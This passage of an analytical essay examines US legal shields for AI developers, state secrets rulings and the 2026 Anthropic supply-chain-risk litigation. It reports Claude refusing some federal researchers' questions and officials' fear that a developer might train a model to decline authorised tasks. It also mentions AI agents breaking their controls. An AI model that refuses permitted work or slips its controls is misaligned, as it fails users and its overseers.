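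Congress ended the suits against the companies in July 2008, by 293 votes to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. The new law required a judge to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified any of several things, including that the company had not given the alleged help, or that it had received a written request describing the programme as authorised by the president and lawful. The judge could check, possibly in secret, whether substantial evidence supported the certificate. The trial judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court rejected the customers' constitutional objections in 2011.

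The 2008 law did not protect the government, and customers kept suing the agency for years. They eventually lost because of secrecy. No court awarded the companies' customers damages for the programme, and Congress prevented such awards without declaring the programme lawful.

This precedent is more worrying for the public because Congress acted after the companies had already helped, while the claims against them still looked strong enough to be a threat. A developer whose model sorts citizens' messages for an intelligence agency could expect similar protection if it had a written assurance that the work was legal. Congress would have less reason to protect a developer from the cyclist's claim, since no agency asked for a leaflet without a warning. Developers can also learn from this precedent to get requests in writing, which at least leaves a record of who asked for what.

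### The shields compared

| Shield | Trigger | What it blocks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contractor defence (*Boyle*) | The government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product conformed, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of | State tort claims over the feature the government approved | Claims over stock products, unspecified faults and, often, missing warnings that the government had no part in |
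| *Yearsley* | The government validly authorised the act, and the contractor stayed within its authority | Liability for carrying out the government's instructions | Claims over the contractor's own choices or unlawful instructions; the contractor can't appeal before final judgment |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | The harm resulted from complying with an order under the Act | Damages for displaced customers, and possibly for physical injury | Harm that the order did not cause; the company can't use the section to recover its costs from the government |
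| SAFETY Act | The department approved the technology in advance, and the secretary declares an act of terrorism | Damages above the required insurance, and punitive damages; with certification, usually the whole claim | Every event without a declaration, and products without approval |
| Public Law 85-804 | An agency promised in the contract to cover a defined, unusually hazardous risk | Nothing; the government covers losses beyond the contractor's insurance | The victim's whole claim; the contractor pays for wilful misconduct by its senior managers |
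| A statute like that of 2008 | Congress passes it, and the attorney general certifies the facts | Whatever claims Congress chooses, including pending ones | Claims against the government, unless secrecy defeats them |

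## When secrecy stops a claim

Even if none of those shields protects the developer of the radar model, the pilot's family still has to prove what the model showed its operators on the night of the shooting, and the US Department of War holds most of the records. The family hasn't sued the department, but the department can still ask the court to keep those records out of the case. American courts apply two rules to such requests. Under the Totten bar, a judge dismisses a lawsuit whose very subject is secret, such as a contract to spy. Under the state secrets privilege, a judge excludes particular evidence, sometimes leaving too little for the case to continue.

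### Secret contracts

In 1861 William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. According to his estate, he spied throughout the Civil War but received only his expenses. After he died, his estate's administrator, Enoch Totten, sued for the unpaid salary. In *Totten v. United States* (1876) the Supreme Court rejected the claim without deciding whether the government owed the money. It reasoned that a spy and his employer both understand that their contract must stay secret, so suing over the contract breaks it. In 2005 the court applied the same rule to a couple who said the CIA had promised to support them after they spied for it during the Cold War.

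The *Totten* rule mostly affects people who made the secret agreement, but it can also defeat claims by outsiders. An AI company that had secretly agreed to sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency probably couldn't sue for unpaid fees. In 1981 the Supreme Court relied on *Totten* when it refused to decide whether the Navy should have studied the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii, because the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. If the Department of War has publicly announced that it is buying the radar model, *Totten* is unlikely to stop a claim by the pilot's family.

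### Who claims the privilege, and what the judge checks

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the procedure for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The privilege belongs to the government, so a private company can't waive it. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.

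The judge examines a secrecy claim more closely when the plaintiff has a greater need for the evidence. If the family can question the radar operators, the judge may accept the claim on a written explanation. If the logs are the only record of what the model displayed, the judge should press harder and may read them in private. But once the judge is satisfied that the logs contain military secrets, the judge must exclude them, however much the family needs them.

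A successful claim can lead to three results.

1. The evidence drops out and the case continues without it. The family can still win with other proof.
2. The defendant loses the evidence for a valid defence. Courts have then often ruled for the defendant, because they think it unfair to hold a company liable when it can't defend itself. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limited this to defences that would actually have succeeded, which a judge can check in private.
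3. The judge dismisses the case, because the parties can't litigate it without an unacceptable risk of revealing secrets.

In a contract dispute with the government, secrecy can stop both sides' claims. The Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft project in 1991 and demanded $1.35 billion back from the manufacturers, whose defence in court relied on details of secret technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were, so the companies kept the money but couldn't collect the $1.2 billion they claimed.

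### The crash behind the privilege

On 6 October 1948, an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber, which crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The plane had taken off to test secret electronic equipment and carried nine crew members and four civilian observers. Six of the crew and three of the observers died. The three observers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

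The Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, first replied only that releasing the report would not be in the public interest. He later formally claimed that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything unclassified. The trial judge asked to read the report himself, and when the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages.

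The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1953 without reading the report. It thought the report would probably mention the electronic equipment, at a time when the country was urgently preparing its defence. It also saw nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash, so it told the widows to make their case with the crew's testimony. They settled for 75% of the original award before the trial court could reconsider the case.

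In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the observers killed in the Waycross crash, learned online that the government had declassified its aircraft accident reports, and she ordered the papers on it. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003), more than 250 pages showed that poor maintenance and training had caused the crash. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press found only a passing reference in the papers to "secret electronic gear", with no details.

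The last surviving widow and the victims' children went back to court for the remaining quarter of the award, arguing that officials had deceived the judges. The Supreme Court refused to reopen the case in 2003. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected a new lawsuit in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally defrauded it, and the judges thought the Air Force could honestly have been claiming secrecy for the workings of the B-29 itself. They also listed details that might have been sensitive, such as the squadron's name and the need for a plane that could fly above 20,000 feet, and doubted that anyone could now tell what would have interested a Soviet spy. The Justice Department opposed a further appeal, which the Supreme Court declined to hear.

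The Third Circuit's caution about spies is reasonable, because small facts can be valuable to someone who already has others. But it supports crossing out the squadron's name, not withholding an account of bad maintenance. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, whose book on the case the Federation of American Scientists summarises, thinks the 1953 court could have upheld the award or had a judge read the report privately. A private reading would not have harmed the Air Force, and would very likely have shown the judge that the cause of the fire could be separated from the secrets.

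### A private company under the government's privilege

After September 2001 the CIA secretly flew terrorism suspects to other countries, where interrogators tortured some of them. In 2007 five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights and knew what they were for. A former employee swore that a manager had told staff the company handled "all the extraordinary rendition flights". The government joined the case before Jeppesen had answered the complaint, and the CIA's director claimed the state secrets privilege.

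In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the federal appeals court for California dismissed the case by six votes to five. The majority assumed that the plaintiffs might be able to prove their claims from public evidence, but thought that any defence would risk revealing whether and how the CIA had worked with Jeppesen. It suggested that the plaintiffs seek reparations from the government or a special act of Congress. The dissenting judges would have sent the case back for the trial judge to rule on the evidence item by item.

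Jeppesen won without having to show that it had taken any care or warned anyone, which makes the state secrets privilege broader than the government contractor defence. But Jeppesen would have had to defend itself if the CIA had stayed out of the case.

Press reports of a secret don't necessarily allow a plaintiff to prove it in court. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court stopped a detainee from questioning two former CIA contractors about a secret prison, even though journalists and a European court had already said it was in Poland. The Court reasoned that answers from the contractors would amount to official confirmation. If newspapers reported that an intelligence agency had used a particular company's model, the company's engineers might still be unable to confirm it in court.

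In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in Southern California alleged that the FBI had paid an informant to record people in their mosques because of their religion. An appeals court held that a 1978 surveillance law, which tells judges to review certain secret evidence privately, had replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it didn't decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the case should end. If Congress wants judges to read classified AI safety records in a damages case, it should say expressly that the privilege doesn't apply.

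### Which AI evidence is likely to be secret

| Evidence | What it could prove | Likely to be classified? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | That the company knew about the fault | Usually not, unless it tested on classified data or under a classified contract | Staff testimony; repeating the tests on a civilian version |
| Government tests | What officials and the company knew before the shooting | Probably | The company's own records from before those tests |
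| Deployment logs | What the model displayed, and whether anyone checked it | Yes, in a military system | Civilian radar tracks, weather records, wreckage |
| Instructions and settings | Who chose the behaviour that caused the harm | Often, in a military system | The settings that the company sells to civilians |
| Contract specifications | Whether the contractor defence applies | Often in part | Public procurement notices |

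The cyclist faces none of these obstacles. The hospitals' logs and the testers' reports are commercial or medical records, and a judge can order the company to produce them on condition that the lawyers keep them confidential. A developer's right under state law to redact what it publishes does not entitle it to withhold the same passage from a court.

The contract specifications may matter most for the pilot's family. The developer could say that a classified document proves the government approved the feature that killed her, and ask for dismissal because it can't show that document to a jury. A careful judge would read the document before ruling. If it covers only how quickly the model must sort signals, the developer has lost no valid defence and the case should go on.

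### Classified tests of frontier models

The June 2026 executive order adds to the secret evidence about AI but doesn't extend the privilege. In section 3, President Trump told officials to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

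The order also told officials to design a framework for voluntary early access of up to 30 days. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model after the government does. Early access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Section 3 rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a victim can't sue officials under the order for missing a flaw. A developer also can't treat a completed review as government approval of its design.

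In the hospital attack, suppose the NSA had told the developer in April that its model would help anyone who claimed to be a security tester, and the gang struck in June. The stroke patient's lawyer would probably never see the NSA's assessment. She could still demand the developer's own test reports and its emails scheduling a fix, and a nondisclosure agreement wouldn't normally stop a court from ordering their disclosure. She would have a much harder time if the company had learned of the fault only from the NSA. A developer that wanted less evidence on file would therefore have a reason to leave the testing to the government.

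Outsiders can't check how well the process works. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, nobody has to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has volunteered that his company submitted its Astra model. The public has also lost its source of government test results. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

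Secrecy about the tests is easy to defend, since a published list of what a model can break into would help attackers, but secrecy about the thresholds is much harder to justify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules for encryption have long stated the key lengths that trigger a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision.

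### Proof and oversight without the secret records

Independent evidence is the family's best hope. Researchers can test the civilian version of the radar model on rainy-day signals, and if it makes the same mistake, the family may never need the military logs. The developer will answer that the military version was different, but it may have trouble proving this without the secret evidence. Government guidance could help such plaintiffs a little. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 federal agencies advised developers to preserve models and test environments for investigators after AI agents break their controls. The advice is voluntary, and it covers training and evaluation, not use in a missile battery.

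Reviewers with security clearances can read material that the family can't. American judges already appoint security-cleared lawyers in some detention cases, but in an ordinary damages suit the government can refuse to let the family's lawyer see the material. A 2008 Senate bill, which Congress never passed, would have made judges examine the evidence itself and allowed them to require an unclassified substitute. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher told Congress that the bill was constructive.

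Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have access to classified records. The Department of War's inspector general could find out whether officers had ignored a warning about rain. But the finding might be classified, and it would not compensate the people harmed. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and a successor may be less willing to embarrass the administration. Under a 2009 Justice Department policy, officials should refer credible allegations of government wrongdoing to an inspector general when the state secrets privilege blocks a case. The policy doesn't address wrongdoing by the developer alone.

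Congressional committees can hear classified evidence in closed session and demand documents from the company as well as the agency. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which he raised reports that officials had ordered the testing centre to stop publishing its findings. Committees can't award damages, but Congress can vote money to particular victims, as the *Jeppesen* majority pointed out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether testing before release should stay voluntary. If Congress made testing compulsory, it could also require a public summary for each model.

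### Employees who know the secret

An engineer at the developer may know that the company never told the department about the rain. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees from retaliation when they report a substantial danger to public safety connected with a contract. To be protected, they must report to someone on a list that includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract and the company's own investigators, but not journalists or the pilot's family. A separate law covers employees of the intelligence agencies' contractors.

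If the information is classified, the recipient must also have authority to see it. A state attorney general usually doesn't, which limits the value of California's whistleblower protection for work on secret contracts. If the engineer gave the logs to the family's lawyer, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. She can usually describe unclassified facts, such as a manager's decision to skip tests in the rain, but she should have a lawyer check what she can disclose before she speaks.

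Someone who makes a proper report can still lose her career. The government can withdraw her security clearance, which she needs for the work, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have generally refused to review the reasons. People who think they lost a clearance in retaliation can appeal internally.

### The British alternative

The *Reynolds* court drew on a British case, *Duncan v. Cammell Laird* (1942), in which the families of men drowned in the submarine *Thetis* sued its builder and judges refused them the plans. The House of Lords later let judges weigh the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence, but this did not resolve cases that depended on evidence too sensitive to disclose.

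Two of the *Jeppesen* plaintiffs, Binyam Mohamed and Bisher al-Rawi, also sued the British government, alleging complicity in their mistreatment. The government settled with them and others in 2010 without admitting liability. The following year the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold secret hearings in an ordinary damages claim without Parliament's permission. Parliament then allowed such hearings through the Justice and Security Act 2013.

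Under the UK's Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can order a closed material procedure if open disclosure would damage national security and a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge reads the secret material, and a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate challenges it on the excluded party's behalf. The advocate normally can't discuss the material with that party after seeing it.

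A British judge could therefore read the radar model's logs and find the developer negligent, while an American judge might have to exclude the logs or dismiss the case. But the family could also lose in Britain because of a document they have never seen, for reasons given in a judgment they aren't allowed to read. For a claimant whose other evidence is weak, the British procedure is still better than dismissal. A claimant with good public evidence may do better in America if the government lets the case go on.

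## What happens when a developer refuses a government demand

A developer that never sells the Department of War a radar model will not be sued by the pilot's family, but refusing can have other serious consequences. Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models to the department but would not let the military use them for two purposes. In 2026, the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

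The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She treats most of its facts as undisputed, often because Anthropic's executives swore to them and the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic has its reputation and billions of dollars in sales at stake, so its account of private meetings deserves some caution. The emails, memoranda and social media posts are firmer evidence.

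### The $200 million agreement and the two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work.

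Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its other customers. By January 2026 the policy covering the department allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

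In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic gave different reasons for keeping its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". An agency may lawfully hold scattered facts about millions of people but never have had enough staff to combine them. AI could combine them, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

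### The memorandum and the deadline

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by then exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Their emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred. In public, he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on both subjects, while the press reported each side's position from unnamed sources.

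Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

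Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one treats the company as essential and the other as dangerous. A state can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts, so the two are not quite contradictory, but it makes little sense to compel a suspected saboteur to build military software. The government never issued an order under the Act, so no court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer has rejected. Such an order might have given Anthropic the protection of section 707.

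On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

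### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the department keep a source out of its national security systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets federal agencies exclude suppliers and subcontractors from their purchases. Neither statute requires a court's approval in advance.

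The justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an "approval role" in operations, attacked the department through the press, and questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He also warned that the company could alter or disable Claude during a war. On 4 March, after the designations were signed, he told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

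Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes have different routes of review. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic challenged everything else before Lin in San Francisco. It told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination under section 4713 until 19 March, ten days after it sued (Anthropic, 2026).

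Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during an active conflict.

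### The California ruling

Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about hidden malicious code and counterfeit parts. Lin held that the law covers covert acts and so does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

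The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, because the evidence showed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. It argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that many other suppliers could deliver sabotaged software, that the department tests each new model before using it, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found no basis for suspecting sabotage.

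The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures won't work and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, none of which discussed such measures. Regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

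For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way anyway. Lin found that the government had failed to prove this, partly because of its own argument. If the department truly feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, signing on 27 February would not have prevented the response.

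She also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to reply before the government labeled it a danger and barred it from federal work. Her ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. Anthropic won a permanent injunction, but the ruling does not require the department to buy Claude. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

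### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 defines the risk more broadly than section 3252, covering sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation by "any person" rather than "an adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can therefore pose a supply chain risk without intending harm.

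The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the majority also resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at a federal agency and on Anthropic's alleged objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

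Lin had given little weight to either incident. The refusals occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The objection was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had assured the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, weaker evidence was enough, because a reasonable fear can rest on incidents that caused no harm.

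According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the majority found the way Anthropic trains Claude enough to support its ruling, since training alone could constrain the military's operations. The majority therefore did not need the theory that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised national security functions.

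The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It viewed the case as a contract dispute and found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. It held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards, and that the department's failure to give the advance notice required by the 2018 Act was harmless. That will be hard to reconcile with the same court's ruling five weeks earlier, in August, that officials should have notified Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

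Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Steptoe reports that she read the 2018 Act as requiring malicious intent and would have ruled the designation unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the Act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but this appears to be a slip for "did not".

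The wording supports arguments on both sides. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary". But the general words about manipulation come after sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, and courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. Training a model to decline a task that its maker has openly said it will decline has little in common with data theft.

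| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Deference | Real, but the government needs an articulable basis for its fear | The decision need only be reasonable, and ambiguities favour the government |
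| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Advance notice | The Constitution required it | Its absence was harmless |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the department considered any | The department showed that none was available |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation stands |

### Refusal or criticism

The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two different statutes. The majority in Washington did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The rulings conflict on free speech because the courts attributed much the same events to different causes.

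There is evidence that the government punished Anthropic for refusing the clause, and also evidence that it punished the company for its conduct in the press. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February as the penalty for refusing, two days before Amodei's public statement, and Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without any such punishment. Both facts suggest that the refusal was the reason. But the quarrel had been in the newspapers for weeks before the threat, and Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that made the risk unacceptable. Anthropic had also worked under the same two restrictions since 2024, and outside the negotiations it had received only praise for Claude's performance.

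The refusal explains why the department no longer wanted Claude, but not why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth demanded in his post. That demand is much easier to understand as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the department's purchases, so both courts may have been right about the measures in front of them.

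### The department's case

The department's best argument is that officers who build a model into an operation need it to respond reliably. The disease researchers could wait for Anthropic to fix the refusals, but an air defence crew can't. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

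Testing before deployment reduces this risk but can't remove it. If a model refuses one in 2,000 requests of some unusual kind, testers who try 1,000 such requests have a (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%, chance of never seeing a refusal. Michael called Claude a "black box", and Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

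The government's argument is weak because every developer's model is a black box, and the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than the others in this respect. To single out Anthropic, it must also argue that a company that has announced what it won't support has a reason to train the next version accordingly. That inference is reasonable, but it is also a reason to test the next version carefully or buy a different model, and Lin thought it fell far short of justifying a fear of sabotage.

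The second argument, made by Thayer, is that accountable officials should control military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from a restriction. Nobody defending a base against drones should have to make that call. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company was offering exceptions to a restriction that would otherwise have had none. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

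Thayer accepts Lin's point that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. His objection has some force where Anthropic is a subcontractor, because a department that buys planning software with Claude inside it may inherit restrictions it never agreed to. Not buying directly from Anthropic wouldn't solve that. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with troublesome subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum didn't mention the problem.

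### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's strongest point is that it knew its model's limits better than the customer did. Amodei told Michael that the restrictions came from understanding how "these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department conducted operations. Accepting the clause would have left the decision to people who knew less about those limits.

Anthropic also asked for very little. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, offered to help it change suppliers, and wanted only to keep two rules the department had worked under for two years. The "veto" Hegseth described was a set of promises in a contract. The government's later behaviour doesn't suggest much fear, either. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had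 begun using it.

Several of these facts call for some caution. The evidence that Anthropic can't access a deployed model, and that its government customers were happy, came from the company's own executives. The government had every reason to rebut the first claim but produced no evidence against it, which makes it believable, though no independent expert has publicly confirmed it. Anthropic also profits from a reputation for being principled. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

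The Clearinghouse's D.C. Circuit docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

### After the rulings

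Both rulings are in force, and together they leave Anthropic partly excluded. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban, the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the department keep Anthropic out of its own contracts. That exclusion covers only work done under those contracts, so a defence contractor may still use Claude elsewhere in its business. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

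Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion would be ten times the maximum value of the agreement it signed in July 2025. Much of the loss Anthropic estimated would come from measures that Lin has blocked, but other developers will have noticed the size of the penalty that officials tried to impose.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision, a procedure called rehearing en banc. The court had not announced an answer by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the Hesai ruling give the full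 court reasons to reconsider. The September decision may no longer stand, so its status is worth checking before relying on it.

The government's appeal of Lin's preliminary injunction is also pending in the Ninth Circuit. The parties had agreed to pause it until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to take the case.

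### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that its contract ruled out using the model for mass domestic surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons, and it published some of the wording. The published limits relied heavily on existing law and departmental policy. OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and supplied the model only through the cloud. After criticism, it added a clause in early March prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

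In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost his own customer, so this is weak evidence about the contract. But the two companies' approaches do differ, because a clause that bans only unlawful surveillance doesn't cover surveillance that the law permits, and this gap worried Anthropic. The language OpenAI added in March partly closes it, depending on what counts as intentional.

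The press reported in February that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. In April Google reportedly signed a classified agreement permitting any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against mass domestic surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The public knows these terms only from company announcements and journalists' sources, so the contracts may contain unreported limits or concessions.

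If Anthropic refused in order to keep frontier models out of certain military uses, these deals show how little one company can do alone. Refusing prevents less harm when another company is likely to step in, and here a replacement was almost certain and arrived the same day. Anthropic could still keep its own model out of uses for which it thought the model unfit, and make the argument public.

### What a right to refuse gives the public

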